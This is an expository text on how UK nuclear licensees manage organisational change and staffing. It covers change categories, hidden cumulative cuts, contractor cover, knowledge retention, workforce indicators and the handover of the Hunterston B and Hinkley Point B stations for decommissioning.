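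The licensee must choose the category as if none of its planned safeguards existed. The head of department will say that a contractor is going to do the missing work. If the licensee took that into account, the possible harm would look small, the proposal would drop to Category 3, and fewer people would check whether the contractor could do the work. The category determines how closely anyone examines the safeguards, so the licensee can't choose it by assuming that they will work. A carefully planned change therefore gets the same initial grade as a careless one. This drawback seems acceptable, because nobody can tell the two apart until somebody has checked the plans.

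The proposal removes a third of the team and outsources part of the licensee's core safety capability, so it belongs in at least Category 2. If this were the only team on the site able to maintain safety cases, the proposal would be close to large-scale outsourcing of an important function, and the rule on borderline cases would put it in Category 1. We assume here that the site has other such teams and that Category 2 is correct.

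### How three small cuts would hide a large one

The head of department could instead propose to remove one post this year, another next year and a third the year after. The team has 12,000 hours of work a year and each person supplies 1,350 hours. Before counting any contractors, the figures would be:

| Proposal | People left | Hours supplied | Hours uncovered | Likely category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
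| First cut | 8 | 10,800 | 1,200 | 3 |
| Second cut | 7 | 9,450 | 2,550 | 3 |
| Third cut | 6 | 8,100 | 3,900 | 3 |
| One proposal for all three | 6 | 8,100 | 3,900 | 2 |

Each cut on its own looks like a small reduction in a team, which is one of ONR's examples of a Category 3 change. The team would end up just as short of people as if the cuts were made together, but ONR would receive no advance notice of any of them.

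This is salami slicing, even if nobody intends to avoid scrutiny and the finance department simply asks for one post to be cut in each annual budget. The best protection is to compare every proposal with the nine-post baseline rather than with the number of people left after the previous cut, so that whoever makes the third proposal has to account for 3,900 missing hours.

ONR's inspectors check the register for linked changes that the licensee should have assessed together. The Safety Directors Forum recommends that a committee periodically look back at all the changes, including the small ones. ONR also expects the periodic safety review to consider their cumulative effect, but that review happens only every ten years, by which time the people who left would be hard to replace.

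### Comparing the options

The Safety Directors Forum says that organisations sometimes choose a solution before deciding what problem they want to solve. It recommends comparing several options, including ways to meet the need without reorganising. In this case the aim is to save money, and cutting the team to six is only one way to do it.

Six people supply 8,100 hours, and supervising contractors takes some of that time. If every ten hours of contractors' work needs one hour from the team, and C is the number of hours the licensee buys:

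12,000 − C + 0.1C = 8,100

C = 3,900 ÷ 0.9 = about 4,330 hours

The three people leaving supplied only 4,050 hours between them. The licensee would have to buy more hours than it gave up, so it would save money only if a contractor hour cost less than a staff hour.

It also has to decide which work to contract out. The team should keep the 600 hours of advice to operators and the 1,200 hours it already spends specifying and checking contractors' analyses. It should probably also keep the 3,600 hours of routine updating, because this work keeps its engineers familiar with the safety cases. The contractor could then take all 2,400 hours of periodic safety reviews and about 1,930 of the 4,200 hours spent assessing changes to plant.

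Another option is to wait until there is less work. In June 2026 ONR announced a rewritten guide to safety cases (*nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026). Simpler safety cases might well take fewer hours to maintain, but the team's workload would have to fall by almost a third for six people to manage without contractors. In the 1990s British Energy's English licensee expected less work and let people go before the workload fell. A careful licensee would wait until its own records showed that the hours had fallen.

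### Risks at the end and on the way

The risk assessment has to cover both the new organisation and the transition to it. For complicated changes, some licensees borrow a method from plant engineering called a hazard and operability study. People from the affected groups work through a list of keywords with an independent chair, and record what could go wrong, why, and what would prevent it.

With the extra contractors, specifying and checking contractors' work would take about 1,630 hours a year. The new team's one contract engineer has only 1,350 hours available, so somebody else must be able to do the remaining 280 or so. The engineers would also do fewer analyses themselves and might gradually become worse at judging other people's.

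An accident at the Paks nuclear station in Hungary shows how outsourcing can separate work from the people who understand its dangers. Tait and Whitehead recount that the station contracted out the operation of a fuel cleaning system in 2000. In April 2003 the contractor cleaned 30 fuel assemblies in a tank without enough cooling. The assemblies overheated within hours, and cold water damaged all of them when the lid was opened. Because the work was outsourced, the station's reactor operations staff had not written, reviewed or approved the procedures. The work in 2003 was also much more extensive than in 2000, so an assessment made at the start of the contract could have missed the danger unless somebody had revisited it.

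Other risks arise only during the transition. New contractors will need closer supervision, and if checking takes two hours in every ten at first, a team of six would be about 430 hours short over a year. Staff who are leaving also need time to hand over their work. An offer of voluntary severance may attract people the team needs to keep. If one of the two criticality assessors accepts it, the team will again depend on a single person for that skill.

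ONR thinks a licensee often cannot make an adequate assessment without consulting the people affected, because they may be the only ones who know how they do their jobs. For example, an engineer might say that operators phone her several times a week with questions that nobody records as work. But staff may exaggerate how busy they are, so the assessor should ask for evidence.

The Safety Directors Forum wants staff involved as early as possible, but warns licensees not to share information about changed roles inappropriately before formal staff consultation. The first assessment may therefore rest on the knowledge of a few people, and the licensee should revise it once everyone can speak openly.

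The Forum's sample risk assessment is a poor model for this. The risk it lists is that staff fail to understand the advantages of a change, and the remedy is a series of presentations and individual meetings. But staff may understand the change and be right to object to it.

### What must be in place before anyone leaves

The assessment identifies enabling actions, which the licensee must complete before the change, and safeguards for use during it. For the safety case team, a sound justification would set at least these conditions:

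- The contractor completes a trial piece of work from a periodic safety review alongside the team, and the team judges it acceptable.
- A second engineer qualifies to specify and check contractors' work.
- The licensee keeps both criticality assessors and does not offer them severance.
- The team leader, who is due to retire within 18 months, has a qualified successor before going.
- People who are leaving record what they know about the safety cases while they still have time to answer questions.
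- The contract gives the licensee the calculations and data as well as the finished reports, and requires the contractor to give notice before replacing key analysts.

The three people should leave one at a time, with a hold point before each departure. At each hold point, the change stops until somebody has confirmed that the conditions are met. This staging differs from salami slicing because the licensee assesses all three departures together, in one Category 2 proposal, before the first person goes.

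ONR expects the licensee to monitor training, overtime and backlogs during the change. The licensee should also decide in advance what results would stop the change. In this example, the last person should not leave while any periodic review is overdue or while checking takes more than one hour in ten. The second limit is needed because the plan leaves a team of six with no spare time. It makes sense to pause at seven people, because a team of that size would have about 900 hours to spare even if checking took twice as long as planned.

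The licensee should also plan how to reverse the change. Where the consequences could be serious, ONR suggests keeping the ability to reverse it for a suitable period. The licensee could keep the money for the three posts in its budget for a year and ask the leavers whether they would return. But they may have found other jobs by then, so the licensee cannot be sure of reversing the change.

### Challenge and approval

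A competent person who is independent of the proposal confirms the category and challenges the assessment. For Categories 3 and 4, the person who proposed the change or a local manager may then endorse it. Category 1 and 2 changes need endorsement from someone, usually more senior, who understands all their implications. The licensee may also consult its nuclear safety committee, which advises it on important safety matters.

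The licensee then sends the Category 2 proposal to ONR at least 20 working days before the planned start. If ONR replies in writing that it wants to review the proposal, the licensee must wait for its agreement. If ONR decides not to, it says so in writing, and the licensee may start early. When ONR reviews a change, an inspector assesses it and writes a report, and ONR then issues a formal document permitting it. ONR can call in a Category 3 or 4 change in the same way.

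ONR's power to withhold agreement is a derived power, meaning that it exists because the licensee has written it into its own procedure. The procedure may provide for ONR's agreement, notification or acknowledgement, but not for approvals, consents or directions, which ONR gives under the licence itself. ONR's position is slightly awkward because it tells inspectors that a licensee's arrangements can be adequate without derived powers, but also expects those arrangements to forbid a Category 1 change until ONR has agreed to it. A licensee that left out this rule would probably struggle to persuade an inspector that its procedure was adequate. Even without the rule, ONR could halt the change under LC 36, though it expects to use that power rarely.

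If a licensee plans redundancies that legally require staff consultation, ONR expects the licensee to tell it before the consultation begins. ONR says this lets it give advice early and arrange for inspectors to assess the proposal. Early notice probably also benefits safety. Once a company announces that jobs are at risk, some people start looking for work elsewhere, and those with scarce skills are likely to find it first. If ONR objected only after the announcement, the licensee could withdraw the plan and still lose those people.

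### Review and closure

After the last departure, the licensee updates its baseline and checks that it has completed every action. Some licensees hold a further review, usually within six months, in which they ask staff how the change affected their roles and workload. For the safety case team, six months may be too soon to tell whether the contractor's periodic reviews are any good. The licensee should keep the change open until its engineers have examined at least one complete review.

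A justification can also become out of date before anyone acts on it. ONR expects the licensee to re-examine a delayed proposal and, if necessary, approve it again. For example, if the department lost another engineer during a year's delay, the original calculation for six people would no longer be valid. A decision to cut the team to five would also need a revised proposal.

### Programmes too large for one proposal

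Some reorganisations affect many departments and take years. Dividing them into parts gives each part a manager who understands it, but one manager may rely on people whom another plans to remove.

Suppose six people take turns being on call to direct the site's response to an emergency. Three departments each plan to abolish a post held by a different one of the six. Each department can correctly say that its own change would leave five people, but all three changes together would leave only three. Those three would each be on call every third week instead of every sixth, and if one fell ill, only two would be available.

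For a reorganisation carried out in steps, the licensee writes an overarching proposal that describes the whole change, the order of its parts, who oversees it, the assumptions the parts share and the risks where they interact. Only separate implementation proposals, each with its own screening, category and justification, authorise anyone to move or leave.

ONR expects the categories of these separate proposals to reflect the combined risk. In the emergency example, each of the three departments should take the other two cuts into account when grading its own. The Safety Directors Forum also recommends grading the overarching proposal. ONR leaves that to the licensee, but a licensee that does so must justify giving any individual proposal a lower category than the whole.

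Assessing each change separately can also miss a gradual loss of clarity about who is responsible for what. Tait and Whitehead cite the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. A 1998 defence review had required a 20% budget cut, and a long series of reorganisations followed. An independent review of the crash listed poor management of organisational change among the causes and found that responsibility had become diluted.

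### The board and the head of safety

A change in senior management can affect safety without altering staff numbers. ONR gives the example of a head of safety who loses a seat on the board or executive team. That person may keep the same job and staff, but the directors no longer have an independent and authoritative safety adviser among them. BNFL had removed its safety director from its executive team before the 1999 inspection of Sellafield. Such a change would probably belong in Category 2 if it also moved important safety responsibilities to somebody else.

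ONR has a separate guide on corporate governance, which helps inspectors understand how a board affects safety and so judge how well the licensee can manage its risks. The MoC process applies to board changes too, but independent challenge is difficult. The directors who want the change may also be the people who approve it, and the employee asked to challenge them may report to one of those directors. Advice from the nuclear safety committee and early contact with ONR therefore matter more for these changes than for a cut in a single department.

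### How far the safeguards work

A person who proposes a change usually wants it to happen, so they can easily overestimate what the contractor will do or underestimate the work left behind. Independent challenge is the main defence against this. The British Energy audit is good evidence that outside inspectors can find safeguards that managers have weakened. It is less certain that a colleague inside the company would have been as frank.

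That audit, together with the failures at Longford and Texas City, also supports assessing changes before making them. They show what went wrong when managers skipped or weakened the assessment, but do not prove that completing one prevents accidents. The case for ignoring planned safeguards when choosing a category rests on logic, and no trial has tested it. The case for hold points and reversal plans also rests mainly on engineering practice and common sense.

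Bureaucracy is a fair complaint when a site makes many small changes. 39 Essex Chambers notes that the recent government review criticised the sector as overly cautious about risk, although the context was licence applications and safety cases. The Safety Directors Forum wants licensees to approve low-category changes promptly and without necessarily sending them to a committee. This saves a lot of work, but a cut split into small changes would fall into these categories, which receive the least scrutiny. A short form is not enough by itself, as the pigment manufacturer Cristal found with its simplified version of 2015.

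Managers also object to delay. Four weeks' notice is short compared with the time needed to train a safety case engineer, and early discussion with ONR can reduce the wait. But delay can prolong uncertainty, which the Forum warns damages morale and may drive people away. The Forum also says that senior managers often push for speed, sometimes with unrealistic deadlines, and that others should challenge undue haste. In its 2026 inspection guide, ONR asks whether the board and executives are willing to delay a programme if they find a problem with organisational capability and have no suitable contingency plan.

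The most serious objection is that licensees grade their own changes. A manager who chooses Category 3 instead of Category 2 avoids notifying ONR in advance. The independent check of the category helps, but the checker usually works for the same company. ONR's sampling is a stronger safeguard because the company doesn't control which entries inspectors choose. However, inspectors may find a wrongly graded staffing cut only after the people have left.

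Sampling the register also cannot find a change that nobody has entered in it. The Safety Directors Forum admits that licensees still carry out many assessments retrospectively because senior managers do not follow the process. It blames a lack of understanding and recommends training. But some managers probably understand the process well enough and skip it because they do not want to wait. The Forum also advises licensees to count their retrospective assessments. If a licensee reported that number to its board by department, the directors could see which managers repeatedly made changes before justifying them.

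## Slow loss of staff and knowledge, and the indicators that track it

A licensee can also lose capability without anyone proposing a change, so the management of change (MoC) process may never start. People retire, resign or fall ill, and their posts stay empty because nobody suitable applies. Sometimes the work grows while the number of staff stays the same.

### A team that weakens without a proposal

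Suppose the invented safety case team was never cut and still has nine qualified people. Over the next two years its leader retires, and one of the engineers takes over on temporary promotion. His old post stays empty in case he returns. Two other engineers leave for better-paid jobs at a new power station, and the licensee replaces them with graduates.

The team now has eight people, of whom six are fully qualified. Assume that each graduate does half as much useful work as a qualified engineer and takes up 150 hours a year of a colleague's time:

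Hours supplied = (6 × 1,350) + (2 × 675) − (2 × 150) = 9,150

The team needs 12,000 hours, so it is 2,850 short. It was only 2,550 short when it had seven people, all qualified. But a vacancy report would show 89% of posts filled.

In principle, the existing rules cover most of the slow loss of staff and knowledge. Temporary promotions count as changes, and ONR expects a formal assessment of absences longer than four weeks. The Safety Directors Forum also wants licensees to put long absences through management of change if nobody is covering the post. The exemption for replacing one qualified person with another does not apply when a new graduate fills the post, because the graduate doesn't meet the competence criteria.

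A vacancy or a new starter looks like an ordinary personnel matter, and the manager may never think of either as a change to the organisation. If the licensee's personnel system doesn't flag the post as part of the nuclear baseline, nothing prompts anyone to assess the change.

Other losses go undetected even if everyone follows the rules. If the two replacements had only just qualified, they would still have met the criteria, and the licensee could have treated them as like-for-like replacements for engineers with 20 years' experience. Workload can also increase without any personnel decision, so ONR expects licensees to have a way of noticing when demand rises faster than staffing.

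### Reviews that do not wait for a proposal

Assessing long absences is the quickest of these checks. The assessment should establish which safety duties the absent person had, who is doing them now, and whether the replacement is competent and has the time. A manager who finds that nobody has taken over a duty can stop the work or find cover.

The annual review of the baseline is slower but covers more. The Safety Directors Forum wants it to confirm that staffing is still adequate and that no unauthorised change has occurred, and to provide evidence that the actions against vulnerabilities are reducing them. That evidence is useful because a recruitment campaign can run for years without producing a qualified person.

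A cumulative review examines the combined effect of events that each seemed minor. ONR lists the cumulative effects of low-category changes as a reason to revisit a baseline. The Forum asks senior managers to look for hidden weaknesses and changes in culture as well.

Reviewers who work only from the register of changes will miss much of this kind of decline. For the eight-person team, the register might list only the temporary promotion, or nothing at all. Reviewers also need to compare the people in post with the baseline and with the people who were there several years ago. An annual comparison can make a steady loss look harmless, because each year's team is only slightly weaker than the last. Comparing today's team and its years of experience with those of five years ago would make the loss much easier to see.

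### What the workforce figures show

Britain's nuclear workforce is growing. Cogent Skills' *Nuclear Workforce Assessment* (2025), the industry's main survey of employers, counted 96,000 people in civil and defence nuclear work in 2024, up from 83,000 a year earlier. Early figures for 2025 put the total above 100,000 (Langford, 2026, *Nuclear workforce passes a hundred thousand across sectors*).

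Part of the apparent growth comes from better survey coverage. Cogent Skills attributed 43% of the 2024 increase to sites that had not taken part before. The number of people in civil operations, for example, rose by 87%, mainly because the survey included new sites.

The UK government's *Sustaining Our Nuclear Skills* warned that an ageing workforce was causing high and rising attrition. The later survey gives some support to the view that the risk from retirement is easing. Between 2023 and 2024 the proportion of workers over 50 fell by 2%, and the number under 20 nearly doubled. The proportion at middle levels of experience also rose, so the industry was not simply replacing experts with school leavers.

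But about 20% of people over 60 still left during the year, compared with 5% to 9% in most other age groups. Retirement is the obvious explanation, although Cogent Skills did not establish why people left. It counted 6,094 leavers and gave this as 8% of the workforce, but 6,094 is only about 6% of the total workforce of 96,000. The 8% may refer only to employers that supplied data on leavers.

Employers recruited 8,768 people in the same year, about 87% of them experienced. The survey did not record how many came from other nuclear employers, so the figure does not show how much experience the industry gained. If one licensee hires a criticality specialist from another, the industry has the same number of specialists and the specialist's former employer has a new vacancy.

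Competition for staff is likely to increase. Employers expected to need 120,000 people by 2030. According to Langford, defence nuclear work employs more than 47,000 people and will need about 65,000 by 2030. Companies in the national skills plan recruited over 2,000 graduates and 4,000 apprentices in its first two years, but roughly three-quarters of them went into defence. Civil licensees therefore got a fairly small share of the new entrants, who will take years to become experts.

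World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear workforce on the rise* cites a 2024 census in which 91% of engineering construction employers in the nuclear sector reported difficulty hiring. These are mostly construction firms, so the figure is a poor measure of shortages inside licensees, but licensees compete with them and with other industries for some of the same engineers. FE News' *Energy and utilities sector needs 360,500 people by 2032* describes a forecast of 114,300 retirements across energy and utilities between 2026 and 2032, on top of 246,200 new jobs.

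Mark Rouse, director of the skills plan, blamed part of the problem on Britain's stop-start approach to nuclear power. He told MPs, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that this approach had stopped the industry investing in the future and made it "quite short term". A company that trains nobody for several years saves money at the time but is short of experienced people a decade later.

National figures can't show whether a particular licensee has enough people. The sector could add 10,000 workers while a station lost its only expert on how reactor graphite ages. Cogent Skills has a contract to produce the national workforce survey until 2028 and plans to improve its data on how the workforce changes. Figures on how long scarce specialists take to qualify, and how many move between nuclear employers, would be especially useful.

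### Finding and passing on critical knowledge

Only some of what experts know is written down. In the crane example, the operating rules give a lifting limit of one metre above the old cable trench, but they may not include the fact that packages tend to tilt, or the reason the engineers rejected a simpler calculation. A successor can follow the limit without knowing this, but may not notice when a change to the crane makes the limit wrong.

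A licensee can't interview everyone in depth, so it has to decide whose knowledge is most at risk. The IAEA describes an attrition risk score that multiplies two ratings, each from 1 to 5. The first reflects how soon the person is likely to retire, with 5 for someone due to go this year or next. The second reflects how hard it would be to replace their knowledge, with 5 for critical knowledge that nobody else has and 1 for common skills. A score of 20 or more means that immediate action is needed.

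Take an engineer who retires in ten months and has critical knowledge of old safety calculations, some of which a colleague shares. She would score 5 for timing and 4 for knowledge:

Attrition risk = 5 × 4 = 20

She would be a priority. A 45-year-old who is the site's only criticality assessor would score 1 × 5 = 5, near the bottom of the scale, although his resignation would do more damage. The score is reasonable for planning retirements but a poor measure of overall risk, because people over 60 made up no more than a quarter of leavers in Cogent Skills' figures. A licensee should therefore deal with every role that has only one qualified holder, whatever the holder's age.

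Once the licensee has chosen the people, it has to record what they know. The Safety Directors Forum describes schemes for the "retention of critical knowledge", in which someone records structured interviews with the person leaving. Good questions for the retiring engineer would include which assumptions she distrusts, what has nearly gone wrong, and whom she calls when the records conflict.

The Forum admits that short notice periods may leave too little time for this. Interviews are also better at recording facts than judgement. Few people can explain everything they notice when they read a doubtful calculation, so the successor needs to work beside the expert on real cases. The licensee could then give the successor an old problem to solve alone and compare the answer with the expert's, while there is still time to find out why the successor missed anything important.

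Some licensees bring retired experts back on short contracts. This helps temporarily, but the Forum rightly treats dependence on such contracts as a vulnerability. Other licensees work together to train specialists in scarce subjects such as criticality. That should increase the national supply, whereas recruiting from one another only moves the shortage from one licensee to another.

There is little evidence that any of this works. The Forum says that good succession and contingency plans helped licensees through the COVID-19 lockdown, but it gives no comparison with sites that lacked them. DESNZ's *Nuclear collaboration completes its mission* (2026) reports the end of a six-year programme to protect skills in a specialised area of nuclear work. The partners produced engineering standards, a glovebox training centre and networks of specialists. They call the programme a success, but the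 announcement gives no measurements of whether people became competent faster or sites lost less knowledge.

A better evaluation would compare successors who had only recordings of interviews with the expert to successors who also worked alongside the expert. A year later, assessors who did not know which group each person was in could set everyone the same problems.

### The indicators

For most activities in the baseline, ONR relies on indicators of staffing, skills and safety results instead of a detailed task analysis.

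Leading indicators measure conditions that could cause trouble later, and lagging indicators measure what has already happened. The Safety Directors Forum lists 38 of them. This table applies some of them to the eight-person team, with invented figures:

| Indicator | Type | Result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts filled | Leading | 8 of 9 | Whether the people are qualified |
| Qualified people in post | Leading | 6 of 9 | Whether they have time for the work |
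| People on temporary promotion | Leading | 1 | Whether anyone is doing their old job |
| Staff with under two years in their role | Leading | 3 | Whether the others are about to leave |
| Roles with one qualified holder | Leading | 1 | How much the role matters |
| Roles with a succession plan | Leading | All | Whether the successors will be ready in time |
| Overtime | Lagging | Up 5% | Hours that staff don't record |
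| Missed training | Lagging | 2 courses | Whether completed courses taught anything |
| Work delivered late | Lagging | 2 periodic reviews | Poor work delivered on time |

Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on what the licensee is trying to predict. Overtime and maintenance backlogs are lagging signs of a staff shortage, because the shortage already exists, but they can still be early warnings of an accident. Licensees should therefore not dismiss lagging indicators as too late to be useful, although ONR wants them only in addition to leading ones.

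Time to competence is also worth tracking. The Forum does not include it in its list, but it tells licensees to consider how long people take to qualify and how quickly staff leave, which together determine how much cover a role needs.

Suppose a criticality assessor takes four years to qualify and the team has two of them. If each has a 7% chance of leaving in any year, which is in the middle of Cogent Skills' range for most age groups, the chance that both are still there after four years is:

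0.93⁴ × 0.93⁴ = 0.56

There is a 44% chance that at least one of the two will leave before a trainee who starts today can replace them, and about a 6% chance that both will. If one is over 60 and has a 20% chance of leaving each year, these figures rise to about 69% and 15%. The calculation optimistically assumes that the two decide independently, but a rival employer or an unpopular manager could lead both to leave.

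A licensee that waits for a resignation before training a third assessor could face a gap of nearly four years, unless it can recruit someone already qualified. This is a strong argument for starting the training while the table still lists two qualified people and no vacancy.

### Whether the indicators predict safety

A site with too few competent people is probably less safe, but it is much less certain that any particular indicator can identify such a site before something goes wrong. ONR's baseline guide cites no study that tests this, and the Forum lists its indicators without saying which are the best predictors or what result should cause alarm.

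The Texas City and British Energy cases support using several indicators, because a low injury rate at Texas City and acceptable running at British Energy gave false reassurance. But the cases are a poor test of whether indicators can predict trouble, because the investigators knew they were looking for it. Other sites may have had equally bad staffing figures but no accident, and nobody would have investigated them.

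Catherine Hausman's study of American reactors did compare many plants, but it tested the effect of new owners, not of vacancies or lost expertise.

To test the indicators properly, researchers would need to record the same ones at many sites, wait several years, and compare the results with later safety problems. They would have to allow for differences in plant age and type. Major accidents are too rare to use for this comparison, so the safety problems might include serious equipment failures or errors that inspectors found in safety cases.

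Britain has too few nuclear sites to show easily whether those with many vacancies have more serious failures. Suppose half of 36 sites have many vacancies and half have few. If serious failures occur once every ten years at a well-staffed site and twice as often at the others, the well-staffed sites would have about nine failures in five years and the others about 18. Even if vacancies had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Five years of British data could therefore fail to confirm a doubling of the risk.

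Pooling data from several countries would help if their regulators agreed on what counts as a vacancy or a qualified person. Until the data are pooled, licensees should use the indicators to decide where to look more closely. They should not take a good score as evidence that a site is safe, and they should usually investigate a bad score before deciding whether to shut anything down.

### Good numbers and bad staffing

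Managers can improve an indicator without improving the organisation. If the board sets a target for filled posts, a manager may appoint somebody who isn't ready. If it wants a successor for every role, the manager can name the same promising engineer for three of them. The succession table would show complete cover, but the plan would fail if two of the three current role-holders left in the same year.

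Setting targets for the number of problems staff report is particularly risky. The Forum's lagging indicators include whistleblowing and anonymous concerns. A rise in these may mean that conditions are getting worse, or that staff have become more willing to speak up. Managers who promise to reduce the number may discourage reports without fixing the problems.

Several measures together are harder to manipulate than one. A manager who declares trainees qualified too early will reduce the recorded time to competence, but may also increase the work that others have to redo. The licensee's internal reviewers should compare both measures and check a sample of the trainees' assessments.

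Averages can hide critical gaps even when the data are reported honestly. A site that has filled 480 of its 500 baseline posts scores 96%, even if the 20 vacancies include its only two criticality assessor posts. The same problem affects figures for groups of companies. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *The NDA group People Report* (2026) brings together staff surveys, workforce data and reports of concerns, after a parliamentary committee asked for information on organisational health. Such a report is useful for following morale and culture across a large group, but to identify critical gaps a board needs a list of the roles with one qualified holder or none.

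A qualified person may also lack the time for a role. Suppose an engineer holds three roles that each take 40% of her working time. Each role looks satisfactory on its own because its holder is competent, but together they take 120% of her time. The licensee can find this overload only by adding up each person's work across all their roles. The Forum warns that even this calculation is no substitute for a line manager who knows how busy people are.

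People can also lose competence while the record still lists them as competent. Some licensees assess people against five tests: whether the assessment is appropriate to the subject, whether the work is the person's own, whether it covers everything required, whether it is recent, and whether its standard is consistent. Recent usually means within the last three to six months, which would exclude an engineer who qualified ten years ago and has managed contracts ever since. British Energy's Scottish licensee had no consistent rule for removing such people from its register.

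## Stations that stop generating and sites being decommissioned, from 2021

A power station that is about to close can lose people faster than other sites, because everyone there knows that their current job will end. Managers also have a legitimate reason to cut posts, since the hazard is falling. The danger is that the station loses people it still needs to manage the remaining hazard.

EDF has faced this problem at the seven advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR) stations it acquired with British Energy. It lists three of them as having stopped generating: Hunterston B in Scotland, Hinkley Point B in Somerset and Dungeness B in Kent. By November 2026, Hunterston B and Hinkley Point B had passed to Nuclear Restoration Services (NRS), a subsidiary of the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA).

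### Why staffing falls in steps

After its final shutdown, a reactor still contains radioactive fuel that gives off heat. Operators have to lift the fuel out, pack it into heavy flasks and send it by rail to Sellafield. At Hunterston B, this took from 2022 to 2025 and involved 4,880 fuel elements and nearly 350 flasks (NRS, *Hunterston B site*).

When 90% of that fuel had been removed, 488 elements remained, and the crew had to be as competent for the last element as for the first. Defuelling also uses some of the station's more hazardous machinery, including refuelling machines like the one involved in the 2004 incident at Heysham 1. The number of fuel handlers therefore has to stay roughly level until the reactors are empty, and can then drop sharply.

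Other duties also end once a station has been defuelled. After the defuelling of Hunterston B, ONR (2025) approved a new safety case and a revised emergency plan that reflected the much lower hazard. By February 2026, ONR had also recorded that the site no longer came under the COMAH rules for major accident hazards.

The dismantling work that replaces these duties involves cutting, heavy lifting, demolition and sorting waste, and a good reactor operator may know little about any of them. The Safety Directors Forum points out that conventional safety may need more attention once a site has removed its nuclear and environmental hazards.

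Suppose an invented station needs nine fuel handlers to cover its shifts, starts defuelling with 12, and loses 15% of them each year:

After two years = 12 × 0.85² = 8.7

After three years = 12 × 0.85³ = 7.4

The station would be short of people before it finished a three-year programme. Recruitment would help little, because someone who joined after a year and took 18 months to qualify would have only six months of work left. The station has to persuade its existing staff to stay, perhaps with a bonus and a promise of retraining. The bonus should be paid only once the last fuel has been removed. If the station pays it on a fixed date and defuelling runs late, staff could take it and leave while there is still fuel in the reactor.

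### A baseline for each stage

A site that is closing needs a series of baselines, as a new power station does, and ONR suggests staged resource profiles with hold points. Its inspectors treat headcount reductions that do not match the work as a possible sign that a licensee is short of money.

A staged baseline for the invented station might look like this:

| Stage | Operating and fuel handling | Radiation protection and waste | Dismantling | Total | Evidence needed before the next stage |
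|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | 120 | 20 | 5 | 145 | Final shutdown; defuelling crews qualified |
| Defuelling | 100 | 25 | 10 | 135 | Checks that no fuel remains; new safety case in force |
| Dismantling | 30 | 35 | 35 | 100 | Waste removed or safely stored; remaining buildings need little attention |
| Quiet period | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | Plans and staff for final clearance |

Between defuelling and dismantling, the site loses 70 operating posts and gains 35 in other subjects, a net loss of 35. If 20 of the operating staff retrain, the licensee still has to recruit 15 people while 50 others leave. A manager who looked only at the net loss would plan for a modest cut and no recruitment.

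The licensee has to wait for the evidence in the last column before making the reduction, even if the programme gives a date. Suppose it expects to remove the last fuel by 30 June and gives the fuel handlers notice for that day. If a damaged element jams in its channel, the site loses them while it still needs them to remove the fuel. The licensee should therefore agree leaving terms that let it extend people's employment.

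ONR has more power over the stages of decommissioning than over staff cuts. Under LC 35, the decommissioning condition, it can require the licensee to obtain its consent before starting the next stage. It could refuse consent for dismantling, for example, if the licensee had too few radiation protection staff. LC 36 has no clause letting ONR require consent for job cuts during a stage.

The licensee also has to grade the reduction correctly. The loss of the 70 operating posts, most of the operating staff, fits ONR's examples of Category 2 changes much better than its example of a Category 4 change, the lowest grade. The Category 2 examples include changes affecting a whole department or a site's emergency response. The Category 4 example is staff leaving at the end of a project, which resembles the reduction only in that defuelling is a project that ends.

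A baseline for the quiet period can be very small. ONR normally rejects a baseline that covers only what is needed to keep a site non-operational, but it makes an exception where the licensee's purpose is to keep the site in that state. The exception does not cover a station that still has fuel to remove.

### The first two transfers

In June 2021 EDF agreed with the government to defuel all seven AGR stations and then hand them over for decommissioning, as EDF's *Transfer complete* (2026) explains. This leaves the fuel with the company experienced in handling it. The drawback is that the licensee changes at about the same time as the work and the mix of staff.

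| Step | Hunterston B | Hinkley Point B |
|---|---|---|
| Generation ended | January 2022 | 2022 |
| ONR confirmed the site was free of fuel | April 2025 | Later in 2025 |
| Fuel elements removed | 4,880 | More than 4,900 |
| ONR granted NRS a licence | 18 March 2026 | By 29 September 2026 |
| Site transferred | 1 April 2026 | 1 October 2026 |
| Staff who moved to NRS | 246 | About 250 |

NRS needed a new licence for each site, and ONR's guidance puts any change that results in one in Category 1.

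The transfer of Hunterston B from EDF to NRS took about a year. ONR's *Regulator receives application for dutyholder change at Hunterston B* (2025) announced NRS's application in March 2025 and gave a planned date of spring 2026, which the companies met. ONR's inspectors examined the preparations for the transfer, the site's emergency readiness and the introduction of a "deconstruction organisation". ONR specialists then assessed the application, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK’s first AGR enters decommissioning*. At the signing ceremony, ONR issued the new licence and signed the papers revoking EDF's, so that responsibility would pass directly from EDF to NRS (ONR, 2026).

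Hinkley Point B followed six months later. *Nuclear Restoration Services taking over control of Hinkley B station* (Thorne, 2026) reported that ONR had granted the licence and the Environment Agency had issued an environmental permit in time for the transfer on 1 October.

Transferring the staff along with the site was probably the most useful safeguard. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Two weeks to go* (2026) lists what was transferred with Hunterston B: 246 staff, thousands of files and records, more than 20 contracts, and six licences and permits. A repair record is easier to use if the person who did the repair works for the same company. The transfer also gave staff a reason to stay after the fuel had been removed.

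The figure of 246 does not show how many people left between 2022 and 2026, or whether the site kept its rarest skills. Specialists at EDF's technical centre, rather than station staff, hold some of the knowledge of AGRs. EDF still needs these specialists for its operating reactors, so NRS has to develop its own experts or secure access to EDF's. NRS does have long experience of the older Magnox reactors, including those at the neighbouring Hunterston A and Hinkley Point A sites, and much of it should be relevant to dismantling an AGR.

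In November 2026 the transfer programme won a national project management award. nuclear-news' *Nuclear power site transfer programme wins national award* (2026) reports that the judges praised its joint governance and collaborative culture, and that the other five sites will transfer over the next decade. The award is reasonable evidence that the handover was well run, but it came only weeks after the second transfer, too soon to tell whether the new organisation has enough of the right people.

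NRS will need some of its staff's knowledge long after their careers end. nuclear-news' *New chapter begins in Hinkley Point B decommissioning* (2026) describes an 85-year programme. By 2038, NRS will dismantle everything except the "safestore", the structure that will hold the remaining radioactive material. The site will then be relatively inactive for up to 70 years while the radioactivity decays, before workers remove the reactor.

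The long wait before dismantling reduces radiation doses, but nobody who ran the reactor will be there to explain it to the people who take it apart. The NII had already shortened the wait. Nuclear Engineering International reported that, in a review published about two years after the 1999 audit, British Energy agreed to finish dismantling its AGRs within 85 years of closure instead of 135. NRS still has to write down what its staff know before they leave, and occasionally check that a newcomer can understand the records.

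### When the closing date moves

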